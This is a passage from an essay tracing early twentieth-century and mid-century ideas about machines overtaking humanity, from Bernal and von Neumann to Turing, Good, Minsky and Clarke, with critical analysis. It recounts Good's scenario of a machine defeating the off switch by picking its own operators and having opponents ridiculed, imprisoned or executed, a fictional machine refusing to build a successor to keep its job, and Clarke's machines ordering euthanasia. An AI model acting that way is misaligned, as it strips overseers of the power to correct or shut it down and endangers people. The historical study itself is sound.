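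Bernal imagined the change beginning with an accident in which an eminent physiologist breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain supplied with blood, which Bernal said experimenters had already managed with a dog, and connect his nerves to apparatus that carries signals both ways. If the early patients found this existence tolerable, it could become the normal end of an ordinary life. A person would spend between 60 and 120 years in a natural body, dancing, writing poetry and making love, and then undergo an unpleasant transformation like that of a chrysalis.

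Bernal's finished being is a short, rigid cylinder. The brain floats in fluid inside it, and an artificial heart, lung and digestive system supplies it with blood. The eyes look into an optical box that can switch to a telescope, a microscope or a television. The cylinder has limbs like a crustacean's on the outside, from tiny manipulators to powerful levers, and organs the brain can use to repair the other parts. Bernal expected such a brain to last three hundred years, or perhaps a thousand.

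Bernal reasoned that if a nerve can drive an electrical device, a brain can also connect to another brain, by wire or by radio. People would at first use the connection to exchange thoughts, and later leave it open until several minds worked as one. He thought such a compound mind could be immortal, because older members would pass their memories and feelings to the group before they died, and new members would take their places. Some members would specialise in perception and others in keeping the rest running. Eventually synthetic material would take over the functions of the brain cells, and the new life would keep, in his words, "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old".

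Bernal called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and claimed that mechanical man was the truer continuation of evolution. He reasoned that evolution turns old parts to new uses, as when part of a fish's gut became a swimming bladder and the bladder became a lung, and that surgeons would do the same with spare nerves. But the surgical changes are not inherited, because Bernal's people have any children before the operation, and those children start again in ordinary bodies. Surgical knowledge does pass from one generation to the next and improve, so this is cultural rather than biological evolution.

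Bernal recognized the practical objection that an unaltered person could operate the same telescopes and levers from outside, without losing a body. He conceded that the first transformed people might perform worse than healthy ones, but answered that they would at least be better off than the dead. Their advantage would come later, when human physiology became the limit on further progress, which he said must happen sooner or later. The whole case for mechanising healthy people depends on this last claim, which he only asserted.

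Bernal did not expect independent machines to take over. He thought people would use artificial life as a tool and would not let it evolve freely outside experiments. But he came close to the idea of self-design, because he expected transformed people to gain control of the medical profession quickly and direct the operations that made more of their kind. He believed that change in general was accelerating, but he did not conclude that putting improved beings in charge of further improvement would make that process accelerate.

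Bernal gave no date for any of this, because he held that one can predict fairly well how a field will develop, but not how fast. The figures he mentions in passing suggest that the preparations would take centuries and what followed would take millennia. He thought stupidity and selfish interests might delay material plenty for centuries, and that journeys between stars would take hundreds or thousands of years. An individual would change within one lifetime, but the old human stock could be replaced as gradually and imperceptibly as life first appeared on Earth.

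### One humanity or two

Bernal gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance". He questioned whether all of humanity would take part, since evolution rarely transforms a whole population and more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. He argued that past aristocracies had not split the species because they differed only superficially from everyone else, who soon caught up, whereas scientists who mechanised their bodies would differ physically. He put experts and like-minded people at around a tenth of the world's population.

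Bernal saw two serious obstacles to scientists splitting from the rest of mankind. Science needs technicians and talented recruits from every part of society, so it cannot easily become a closed caste. Scientists are also emotionally conservative, and he thought the idea of abandoning everyone else would shock them more than anyone. But he expected both obstacles to weaken. Scientific corporations might become rich and independent enough to run their largest experiments without asking outsiders, who would be less and less able to judge those experiments. Under a secure Soviet state (he was a Marxist), scientific institutions might gradually become the government. Meanwhile, the masses could be comfortable and docile and believe they were free.

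Bernal was less certain what would happen to ordinary people. If there were not room for both kinds on one planet, the better organised kind might reduce the numbers of the other "in self-defense". If the new kind had already moved into space, the old could keep the Earth as a human zoo, managed so well that its inhabitants did not know they were being observed. Bernal remarked that this should please both sides. His calm is hard to share, particularly because he also wrote that by the time ordinary people noticed something terrifying had happened, it would be too late for them to act.

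### Reading the stories as evidence

In Campbell's 1932 story, machines outlive humanity, but in his 1935 story they leave a similar race to recover, so neither can safely be read as his forecast. Čapek complained that critics were paying too much attention to his robots, and wrote in a 1924 reply that he was much more interested in men. The reply appears in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, an online guide to the play.

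Stories are better evidence of which ideas were available, and to whom. By 1929 anyone who bought *Weird Tales* could read about machines designing their own offspring. Bernal's ideas also spread quickly. *The Man of the Future*, a newspaper article in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, described his book to general readers under the heading "Brain in machinery network". The novelist Olaf Stapledon acknowledged Bernal's influence in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937), according to SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*. Winston Churchill referred to *R.U.R.* in a 1931 essay on the next fifty years, according to Taylor and Dorin in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*.

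The human population shrinks in works by Čapek, Wright and Campbell. These writers were, respectively, a Czech playwright, an English critic of birth control and a young American writer, and they are unlikely to have had the same theory of machines. A general anxiety about falling births seems a more likely explanation, though three works cannot establish it, and they certainly cannot show that advanced machines would make people stop having children. Nor are they a fair sample of what people thought about machines. Glenn's survey also includes a mechanical nurse that takes its orders by number and an automated apartment that captures a guest it mistakes for a burglar.

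Fiction is weakest as evidence about how fast machines would improve, because writers set the pace to suit the plot. In Campbell's story, nearly ten thousand more invading ships are only days away, so the machines have to invent their successors overnight to save anyone.

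## Why did early computer scientists expect machines to overtake people quickly?

By 1948 electronic computers were running, and some of the people who wrote about machines surpassing humanity had helped to design them. They expected a quick change for different reasons. Von Neumann showed how a machine could, in principle, build one more complex than itself. His idea came first and has the firmest reasoning behind it, but it has the least to do with speed. Turing thought that machines that could learn would soon overtake people, partly because they would never die. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that machines would design better machines in rapid succession, and Marvin Minsky, a computer scientist at MIT, expected something similar of programs.

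### Von Neumann's threshold

Living things descend from ancestors far simpler than themselves, yet a machine seems able to make only things simpler than itself. A machine tool, for instance, is more complicated than the parts it makes. Von Neumann gave the general reason in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). An automaton, meaning a machine that runs by itself on fixed rules, needs a complete description of whatever it is to build, plus rules for building it, so it seems bound to be more complicated than its product. Von Neumann remarked that anyone can put himself in a state of mind where it looks obvious that complexity can increase from maker to product, or obvious that it must decrease, though these conclusions contradict each other.

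Von Neumann had already worked out a way around the problem. In September 1948, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he asked his audience to imagine a reservoir where large numbers of simple parts float, of about a dozen kinds. He had described the scheme to friends that June, with parts that included rigid girders, a "muscle" that shrinks to nothing when stimulated, an organ that welds parts together and another that cuts them loose. He wanted to know whether someone could assemble such parts into a machine that would build exact copies of itself.

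The obvious obstacle is that the machine would have to carry a description of itself, and that description would have to include the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided the regress by using the description twice, once as orders and once as something to copy:

1. Machine A builds whatever an instruction describes.
2. Machine B copies any instruction without carrying it out.
3. A controller, C, has A build the new machine and B copy the instruction. It then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it.
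4. The whole assembly, A with B and C, receives an instruction that describes A, B and C.

The assembly now builds another assembly like itself and gives it the same instruction. The instruction never has to describe itself, because B copies it without interpreting it. Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene and noted that random changes in it would act like mutations and usually be fatal. But he also let the instruction describe an additional machine, F, which the assembly would build alongside each copy of itself. A change in that part of the instruction doesn't harm reproduction, but the descendants build a different F.

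Von Neumann argued that machines below some minimum size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones can build machines at least as complex as themselves. In the Illinois lectures, he added that above this size the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts but admitted that he had no good estimate.

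The 1949 passage makes a claim about construction, though its wording is close to the idea of an intelligence explosion and Muehlhauser's timeline credits it with coming very close to that idea. When a machine of this kind builds something more complex than itself, the extra complexity comes from a longer instruction, as von Neumann pointed out in 1948. The builder does not devise the better design. Somebody has to write the longer instruction, or it has to arise through mutation. If mutation supplies the designs, the process is natural selection among machines, much as Marshall had imagined it in the 1860s, and it might be extremely slow. "Explosive" here means only that each generation can exceed the last, however long a generation takes.

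Another problem was that nobody knew what "complication" was. Von Neumann had in mind something like ability, meaning how involved a machine's purposeful operations are rather than how intricate it looks. This is closer to intelligence than a count of parts would be, but he couldn't define it, and he told his audience that the whole subject would remain vague until someone did. He thought the threshold would still exist if one merely counted parts, but a machine can have many parts without being clever.

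John von Neumann did not expect machines to match the human brain soon. The ENIAC, the largest computer at the time, had about 20,000 vacuum tubes, while a human brain had some ten billion neurons. The tubes were faster than neurons, but he reckoned that, even measured in powers of ten, engineers had come less than half the way from a single tube to a brain. His friend Stanislaw Ulam later reported that von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but that remark concerned technology in general.

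### Turing's machines that never die

Turing's claim was about intelligence from the start. He presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester, in which a guest gave a talk and then a panel argued with him. The regular panellists included the mathematician Max Newman, an old colleague of Turing's, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

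Turing supposed that engineers could build machines that learned from experience, as a child does. Such machines would not die, and they could become cleverer by talking to one another. He concluded that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control.

A scientist spends twenty or thirty years learning what others already know, works for perhaps forty more, and dies with most of that skill unrecorded. A machine that had reached the same standard would keep working and learning. So Turing had good reason to think that machines that matched people would go on to surpass them.

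The fact that machines don't die is a better reason to expect them to overtake people eventually than to expect it soon. An undying machine that learned at a human pace would need decades to pass the best individuals. It would take longer to pass humanity as a whole, which doesn't die either and keeps much of what it learns in libraries and schools. Turing's prediction of "not long" therefore depends on machines that learn faster than people, or on a great many of them in conversation. He may have taken the speed for granted, since computers were already much faster than people at arithmetic. His machines also don't redesign themselves in this argument. They accumulate knowledge, which doesn't by itself make each year's gain larger than the last.

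Turing gave another warning in 1951, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). If a machine could think, he said, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He allowed that people might keep machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that humans as a species would still feel greatly humbled. He seems to have been more confident that turning off the power would work than Good was twenty years later.

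### Good's lizard, baby and Newton

*Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), a research lecture that IBM printed, contains a clear early statement of the idea of an "explosion" in machine ability. (A perceptron is an early kind of artificial neural network.) Good said that once somebody designs a good enough machine, it can design a better one, and an explosion will clearly follow. He predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines dealt with the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good returned to the idea of an explosion for two decades, and later traced it to a book review he had written in 1951.

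In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good used an argument from evolution to address how capable a machine would need to be and how anyone could build it. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors were human for only about a million of those years, less than a thousandth of the total. Good inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the "latent intelligence", meaning roughly what an animal is born with before any education, of a small lizard that could not play draughts at all.

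I. J. Good thought that a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would probably cost many times as much as one with a lizard's intelligence. But he thought a machine with the latent intelligence of the baby Newton, or better, would cost only a small percentage more. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

The step from lizard to baby is the shakier one, because years of evolution are a poor measure of how hard something is to engineer. Evolution was not a search for intelligence, and much of that time went on cells and bodies. A stage may have lasted a long time because nothing favoured the next one, or passed quickly because it built on earlier ones. Machines had also acquired some peculiarly human skills before they had the abilities of a lizard. By 1962, as Good himself reported, programs could play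 draughts and prove elementary theorems. One had shown that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by matching the triangle with its mirror image, a neater proof than its programmers would have found. Good could fairly answer that these skills were narrow and that he meant a general capacity to learn, but then he was using the fossil record as a guide to a capacity he could not measure in a machine.

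His claim about Newton is better. An ordinary baby and a future genius have brains of about the same size and design, so anyone who could build the first should not find the second much harder to build. If that is right, machines would quickly pass the level of ordinary people once they reached it. This is a reason to expect a sudden change even if machines don't design anything.

Good expected "an explosive development in science" once machines as capable as an educated Newton were working on their own successors. A note defines "explosive" as far faster than any science had developed before. He forecast "giant strides every month" on urgent problems, including medical ones, and thought the machines might push human scientists into a minor role. The elimination of disease would cause overpopulation, and robots would cause unemployment, so the machines would have to propose political and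 economic remedies for problems they had created. He ultimately wanted only one of these machine oracles, under United Nations control. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines might meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves.

"For what it is worth", he guessed that all this would happen in 1978, sixteen years ahead.

### The possibility of a ceiling

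Good considered that he might be wrong about how far machines could go. They might be very useful, translating languages and writing poetry at great speed, but still not match gifted people. In that case, he wrote, the main hope of an explosion would lie with specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that machines had no such limit, and added that if they did, the geniuses produced by the breeding programme might remove it.

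Good gives his reasons in another note, which is more careful than the essay. Perhaps people aren't much cleverer than they are because a brain with too many neurons becomes impossible to organise, as firms and countries can become too large to run. Good preferred anatomical explanations. A bigger head would make people top-heavy, a taller body would strain the bones, and neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals. These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence stops at the human level, since a machine in a large room doesn't need a body to carry it, but they don't show whether progress above that level would be easy.

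An editor of the book suggested in a comment that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make headway. The editor's example was psychical research, which is a poor one because the best minds may have failed there simply because there was nothing to find. But if designing a better mind is itself an intractable problem, Good's intelligence explosion would stall however brilliant the machines were.

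### The argument of 1965

Good's best-known version, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes up only a few lines. Gizmodo has called it a "simple and elegant proof". Laid out in full, with the step that Good left unstated, it runs as follows:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses anybody at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
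3. So the ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than any person can.
4. Since people managed to design this machine, it can design one better than itself.
5. The better machine is also a better designer, so the same thing happens again.
6. Each improvement makes the next one no harder. (This is the unstated premise.)
7. So machine intelligence grows explosively and leaves human intelligence far behind.

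On the first premise, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. This is compatible with his earlier guess of 1978, since he could think that the most likely year and still allow for delay. He expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, with many elements working at once, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters and receivers tuned to one another. It would learn through reward and punishment, as a child does. Much depended on funding. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole person would cost about a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would pay more than a small fraction of that before seeing the machine work. He hoped that the achievements of people and computers working closely together would persuade funders to spend more by about 1980.

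The fourth step is less secure than it looks. Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but teams design computers, using the work of other teams. A machine could be better than each engineer on a project and still be worse at the job than all of them together. Running many copies of the machine, or running it very fast, may well solve this problem, and Good did expect electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons. Still, the first ultraintelligent machine might not be enough by itself, particularly if it cost as much as he feared.

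Good raised another objection, taken from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could instead improve itself, gradually acquiring new equipment until nobody would recognise it.

Good also wanted to correct B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

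This aside matters more for the speed of the change than the famous passage does. The explosion Good described in 1965 starts with an ultraintelligent machine, which by his definition is far beyond any person, so machines have already overtaken people by then. Good attributed the earlier rise from human level to the doubled budget, but gave no calculation to support this. In the 1962 essay the explosion starts with a machine of about Newton's ability, so that version is more useful for understanding how machines would overtake people.

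### Does each improvement make the next no harder?

The argument's sixth premise is the most open to doubt, and Good never defended it. He wrote in 1959 that an explosion would "clearly" occur, and in 1962 and 1965 that it would "unquestionably" occur.

Suppose that an ultraintelligent machine takes two years to design a successor twice as able as itself, and that a machine with twice the ability does design work twice as fast. After ten rounds, the newest machine would be about a thousand times as able as the first. How long the ten rounds take depends on how quickly the design work gets harder.

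| Each redesign, compared with the one before | First three redesigns | All ten redesigns |
|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months | just under 4 years |
| Twice as hard | 2 years each | 20 years |
| Three times as hard | 2 years, 3 years, 4½ years | about 227 years |

In the top row, each redesign takes half as long as the last, so the total time stays under four years, however many redesigns there are. Mathematically, ability becomes infinite at a finite date, which is called hyperbolic growth. In the middle row, ability doubles every two years. This is ordinary exponential growth, which is fast by most standards but has no sudden break. In the bottom row, every machine is also twice as good as its predecessor, but progress becomes very slow.

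The premise as written is therefore stricter than the argument needs. The redesigns can become harder and the process can still run away, as long as difficulty rises more slowly than ability. Ray Solomonoff, another pioneer of artificial intelligence, later worked out equations for growth of this general kind. A runaway cannot happen if difficulty keeps pace with ability or overtakes it. Whether it does is an empirical question about engineering that can't be settled from the definition of ultraintelligence, and researchers now try to estimate the answer from records of how much effort past improvements took.

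Construction also takes time. If each machine takes six months to build, the ten redesigns in the top row take nine years instead of four. Ability can then double at most once every six months, however clever the designers become, unless they also find faster ways to build.

Good and his contemporaries knew of reasons why improvement might get harder. Von Neumann said in his Illinois lectures that a computing machine depends on a balance among its parts. He compared a machine with one part too fast for the others, or with too small a memory, to a badly designed heat engine. If a machine needs this balance, a designer cannot keep improving the processor alone, because the gain will disappear unless everything else improves too. In 1962 Good repeated R. A. Fairthorne's caution that experiments with small artificial neural networks might mislead people about large ones, much as a small model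 can mislead a mechanical engineer. Neither point shows that difficulty would grow faster than ability, but both are reasons not to call the opposite unquestionable.

On the other hand, a cleverer designer may notice kinds of improvement that its predecessor could not have conceived. Good took this possibility seriously enough that he declined to guess what principles later machines would use. He was probably right, but not knowing those principles also makes the timing harder to predict.

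Good's undemanding definition of an explosion also helps his case. By "explosive" he meant only that science would advance faster than it ever had. A thousand copies of one very able machine might achieve that even if neither people nor machines ever found a better design. His forecast of giant strides in medicine could therefore come true even if the sixth premise were false, but the endless succession of better machines requires that premise.

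### Minsky's self-improving programs

In a September 1966 article, excerpted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, Minsky wrote that a program could improve itself only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. Given a model of its own workings, it could then treat self-improvement as another problem to solve.

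Minsky thought existing programs were "not quite smart enough" for this, because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. This limit resembles von Neumann's lower range, in which machines produce only simpler machines, except that Minsky was discussing problem-solving ability rather than parts. He expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement.

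"Evolutionary" is a loose word here, because a program that studies itself and keeps the changes it recognises as improvements is working more like an engineer than like natural selection. The passage does not give Minsky's reasons for "rapid", but one possible reason is that programs are quick to alter. Good had remarked in 1962 that programmers could by then modify a program in minutes, where it had once taken weeks. A program that rewrites itself can avoid much of the construction time that would slow Good's expensive hardware, at least until it needs a bigger computer.

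However, the need to recognise an improvement could slow self-improvement considerably. A program can easily tell whether a new version sorts a list faster, but it is much harder to tell whether the new version has better judgement, since the program has only its own judgement to go by. It might have to try the new version on real problems and wait for the results, which in medicine could take years.

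Minsky gave no date. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes him as saying that it was hard to know how close the threshold was, but that the world would not be the same once machines crossed it. He also thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". Good's footnote about heads and bones supports this view, because the limits on the size of human brains do not apply to computers. Minsky wondered whether people could keep some sort of control over the machines, "assuming that we would want to".

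### Docility and the off switch

Good opened his 1965 paper by declaring that the survival of man depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at no less than 100,000 million pounds, and Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". But he noted that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might either give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make it redundant.

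Much of this uncertainty comes from a condition Good attached to his best-known sentence. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because a machine that will honestly explain how to control it is already largely under control, and a machine that isn't under control could give advice that sounded just as good. The condition also has to hold before later machines arrive whose workings Good did not expect to be able to guess. If the intelligence explosion were as fast as he thought, people would have little time to find out whether the machine was docile or just persuasive.

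In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also considered Turing's passing suggestion that people could always switch the machine off, in passages that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces.

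Good imagined how a machine might prevent this, at first without force, by giving advice that its owners would find sensible. It could recommend who should operate it and advise paying them well. It could choose older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

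The scenario shows that a switch is only as reliable as the people who operate it, and that a machine whose advice is worth a megakeynes will have considerable influence over who those people are. It doesn't show that a machine would want to do any of this. Butler had made human safety depend on the machines' need for human attendants, but in Good's story the machine gets rid of that need by choosing its attendants.

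The same paper describes Good's zombie world, in which unconscious machines outlive humanity. He gave it a utility of zero because nobody would be there to take an interest in it. He thought that many past human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, had negative utility, and that an unconscious world would be preferable to them.

Good's ranking depends on his judgement of the past. Someone who thinks most of those hard lives were worth living would rank the zombie world well below them. The comparison also doesn't settle whether to risk a decent society for one without consciousness, since a decent society scores above zero. Good did not claim to know that machines would lack consciousness. In 1962 he had written that they might feel pleasure and pain, and in 1965 he listed whether to dismantle an obsolete ultraintelligent machine among the ethical problems.

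## How did writers of the space age place machines in biological and cosmic evolution?

Good used the age of the human race to estimate how hard a thinking machine would be to build. Between about 1960 and 1985, other writers placed machines in a much longer history that began with the first cells or even the first stars. Several of them had careers in astronomy or spaceflight. On that scale, machines replacing people looked like one more stage in a process billions of years old, and most of these writers were calm about it. But they were also tempted to treat the resemblance between the past and the future they described as evidence that this future would happen.

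### The tools that made man

The British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke published "The Obsolescence of Man" in *Playboy* in 1961 and included it as a chapter in *Profiles Of The Future* (1962). He revised the book for decades. Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, reprints much of the chapter from the 1999 edition, which mentions a 1997 chess match.

Clarke began with a primate that picked up sticks and stones about a million years ago. Tool users needed to walk upright and have skilful hands, and no longer needed large canine teeth, so their descendants came to look more and more like people. Clarke concluded that "tools invented man", and that by using tools the ape-men had started a process that ended in their own extinction. In his view, people had now made a tool that would be their successor, and technological evolution, which is far quicker, had taken over from biological evolution.

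Anthropology supports the first half of Clarke's argument. He quoted Sherwood Washburn of the University of California, who held that the success of the simplest tools had started the whole trend of human evolution. The second half is an analogy, and it doesn't match the first. The ape-men were succeeded by their own descendants, whose bodies had changed through living with tools, and not by the tools themselves. If the same thing happened again, computers would change people, which is close to what Butler had concluded in 1865 from a very similar example of an ape using a stick. Clarke noticed the difference and called it "a fascinating twist in the plot", but at that point he was no longer arguing from precedent.

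### Flesh as an engineering material

Clarke's better argument, which doesn't depend on prehistory, is that living tissue is a poor material for building a mind. An eye is a camera made of water and jelly. Anyone who closes one eye and stares at the middle letter of the word "photography" will find that the letters at both ends blur. No known animal can detect radio waves. A body also has to grow several billionfold as it forms and then continually rebuild itself, which uses most of its energy.

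In the 1950s a neurophysiologist declared that an electronic model of the brain would be as large as the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to cool it. Clarke replied that transistors had already made this estimate obsolete. Engineers could pack about a hundred thousand components into a cubic foot in the 1950s, a million in the 1960s and hundreds of millions by the 1970s (he must have added the last figure in a later edition). The brain was still about a thousand times denser, but the density of electronics had risen roughly a thousandfold in two decades. Another such rise would match the brain in the 1990s, although Clarke didn't work out that date himself. He thought a computer as powerful as a brain need be no bigger than a matchbox.

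These facts are good evidence that a better thinking device than the human brain is possible, but much weaker evidence that anyone would soon build one. A neuron may have thousands of connections, so it isn't equivalent to one electronic component. A cubic foot of components also can't think until somebody knows how to connect them, and Clarke himself wrote that nobody expected to fully understand how the brain works in the foreseeable future.

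He also conceded that intelligence might arise only from life, since metal ores do not turn into computers on their own. But he thought that intelligence, once it existed, could discard life.

### Machines in space

Clarke calculated that if the known universe shrank to the size of the Earth, the part where people can live without protection would be about the size of an atom. Machines can withstand extreme temperatures and pressures, and can last through journeys that take centuries. This is a convincing argument that machines will do most of the exploring.

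Clarke then claimed that intelligence might reach its full potential only in space, because struggle develops it. He compared people who stayed on Earth to whales and porpoises, whose ancestors left the land for the sea, where he thought life made few demands on their large brains. But a harsh environment improves a species because its less capable members die before they breed. Space probes don't improve this way, since engineers on Earth study each failure and design the next probe.

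Forty years later Clarke (2003), in *Tomorrow's Explorers*, found further support in the order of space travelers. Dogs flew first, then chimpanzees, then people, and since the last Moon landing in 1972 only machines had left for other worlds. He thought the pattern too remarkable to be a coincidence. It probably wasn't one, but the explanation is more ordinary, since engineers tested their capsules on animals to protect people, and governments stopped paying to send people to the Moon. Clarke himself had written in the foreword to his 1999 edition that the date of a return to the Moon depended as much on politics and economics as on technology.

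Clarke was cheerful about the prospect of humanity's end. He expected a brief golden age of partnership with machines, after which people might merge with them, as Bernal had proposed, until the organic part became a hindrance. He reasoned that since no individual lives for ever, there was no reason to expect the species to. He considered the idea of malevolent machines absurd and thought that greater intelligence brings greater cooperation.

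Clarke gave no evidence for that last claim, and people could fare badly even if it were true, just as the ape-men died out without anybody needing to hate them. The same chapter quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that people might be unable to criticise a machine's decisions until long after the criticism mattered. Clarke inferred that even machines less intelligent than people could escape human control because of their speed.

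### Clarke's dates

Clarke says in his introduction that the book is about what will happen, not when, but it ends with a chart of dates. A member of a pilots' forum, tinerj, has copied out some of them. The chart puts the arrival of artificial intelligence in 2000 and machines exceeding human intelligence in 2080, which leaves eighty years for the golden age. In a 1964 BBC broadcast recalled by Fortune (2024), Clarke said that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future world would be machines rather than men or monkeys.

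By 1968 Clarke had changed his mind about the eighty years. *The Mind of the Machine* described a chain reaction in which machines as intelligent as humans would rapidly improve themselves. Computer generations might by then last only a few months, and a "very few" of them would produce an ultraintelligent machine. Clarke quoted Good and used Good's term, so he probably took the idea from him. In an article of about 1970, Clarke wrote that ultraintelligent machines would probably exist by 2001. He had brought the date forward by almost eighty years in less than a decade, and gave no calculation for either date.

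But Clarke didn't expect machines to displace people any sooner. In the 1968 essay, people and ultraintelligent machines live side by side, probably for many centuries. The human population might be as low as a million, most of the land has returned to wilderness, and the machines have their own civilisation in the deep sea or in orbit. Clarke compared this arrangement to that of the Amish of Pennsylvania, who prosper inside a larger society whose values they have largely rejected.

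The comparison leaves out that the Amish are safe because they live among other human beings, under laws that protect them. Clarke had to assume that the machines would be as tolerant, but elsewhere in the essay he was less sure. If the machines decided that a million people were too many, he wrote, they might order euthanasia for anyone with an IQ below 150, though he hoped this wouldn't be necessary. He was at least half joking, but nothing in the essay rules that outcome out. In the long run, he thought the machines might leave for other parts of the galaxy, or that humanity's role might be to create God rather than worship him.

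### Older worlds

The idea that machines succeed living things throughout the universe goes back at least to *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966) by Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), the historian of astronomy Steven Dick names them among those who had raised the possibility of a "postbiological universe", in which most intelligence has evolved beyond biology into artificial intelligence.

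In a passage that Clarke quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*, MacGowan and Ordway declared that any general-purpose computer could think, by any definition of thinking, provided that the definition was explicit. That condition makes the claim much safer than it sounds, because anyone who can define thinking as a series of exact steps has already told a programmer what to write. Clarke called the condition "the joker", because there must be almost as many definitions of thinking as there are thinkers.

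Dick thought that nobody had carried the idea to its logical conclusion, and set out the reasoning it needs:

1. The oldest stars like the Sun formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence takes about five billion years to evolve, as it did on Earth, the first intelligent beings could have appeared some 7.5 billion years ago.
2. Technological civilisations may last a very long time.
3. Culture changes far faster than genes, so a civilisation needs only thousands of years to build minds that surpass its own.
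4. So most of the intelligence in the universe is probably artificial by now.

The first step rests on measurements of the age of the universe and a guess that other planets would take as long as Earth did. Dick acknowledged that the second rests on a single known example, human civilisation, which shows only that such a civilisation can last about a hundred years after inventing radio. The third step is the important one for human succession, but it assumes that civilisations build artificial successors, so the argument cannot help a reader judge whether humans will. The only civilisation anyone has observed had not done so.

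In the 1980s Frank Tipler used the same immense ages to reach the opposite conclusion. He supposed that an advanced species would send out self-reproducing machines of the kind von Neumann described, as intelligent as people but under their makers' control. These machines could fill the galaxy in a few million years. Since they aren't here, Tipler concluded that no such species exists. Dick did not think this followed rigorously, but he took the puzzle seriously. The puzzle is awkward for anyone who expects machines to succeed living things everywhere, because the older and more capable such machines might be, the stranger it is that nobody has seen any.

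### Surrender through rivalry

*AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a passage, which it dates to 1966, that offers an explanation of why people would hand over power to machines. It begins with political leaders slowly realising that someone could build a machine with superhuman thinking ability. Building one would take a major national effort, and any country that paid for it would want to use it for major decisions.

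The government would then face what the writer called an "awful dilemma". Limiting the information the machine received would make its advice worse, but setting no limits would in effect surrender the country to the machine's judgement. A country led by a superior and unemotional intelligence would soon dominate the rest, so some government would eventually choose to set no limits. The others would have to do the same or submit. The writer expected this to end in a single authority over the Earth.

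Muehlhauser credits the passage to Cade, but his list of references contains no work by Cade, so the attribution remains unconfirmed. The passage uses the same logic as the treatise in Butler's Erewhon, with governments in place of mill owners. Each government does what is best for itself, and together they make human rule impossible. The argument doesn't depend on biology or require the machine to want power.

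The weak point in the argument is the move from taking advice to surrendering control. A government could follow the machine's advice on steel production and overrule it on war, and its rivals might find it hard to tell whether complete obedience would work better. That possibility is less reassuring if the machine is usually right, because overruling it would then harm the country. The passage is the gloomiest of the period. Good had hoped that the United Nations would control a single machine oracle, but here the single authority emerges from a race that nobody has agreed to. The writer gave no date more specific than "the foreseeable future".

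### How fast do machines evolve?

In *Man in the Universe*, the astronomer Fred Hoyle (1966) described the history of life as a gradual shift from chemistry to electronics, by which he meant nervous systems. The first living creatures were entirely chemical, and plants still have no organised way of processing data, but an animal that moves purposefully needs one. Calling a nervous system "electronics" is fair because nerves carry electrical signals, but it makes the computer look like the next step in evolution before any reason is given to think so.

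In *Xenology*, a study of what extraterrestrial life might be like, Robert Freitas (1979) divided the evolution of machines into three kinds and guessed how fast two of them would go. In directed evolution, living beings design each new model, test it and drop the failures, as people do with cars and aeroplanes. Freitas put this at ten thousand to a hundred thousand times the speed of biological evolution. The higher figure comes from horse breeding, which took three hundred years to produce a tiny horse much like one that had lived thirty million years before. Minsky, whom he cites, thought the ratio might be as high as a million, because designers can combine separate improvements directly, while in nature they come together only through chance recombination.

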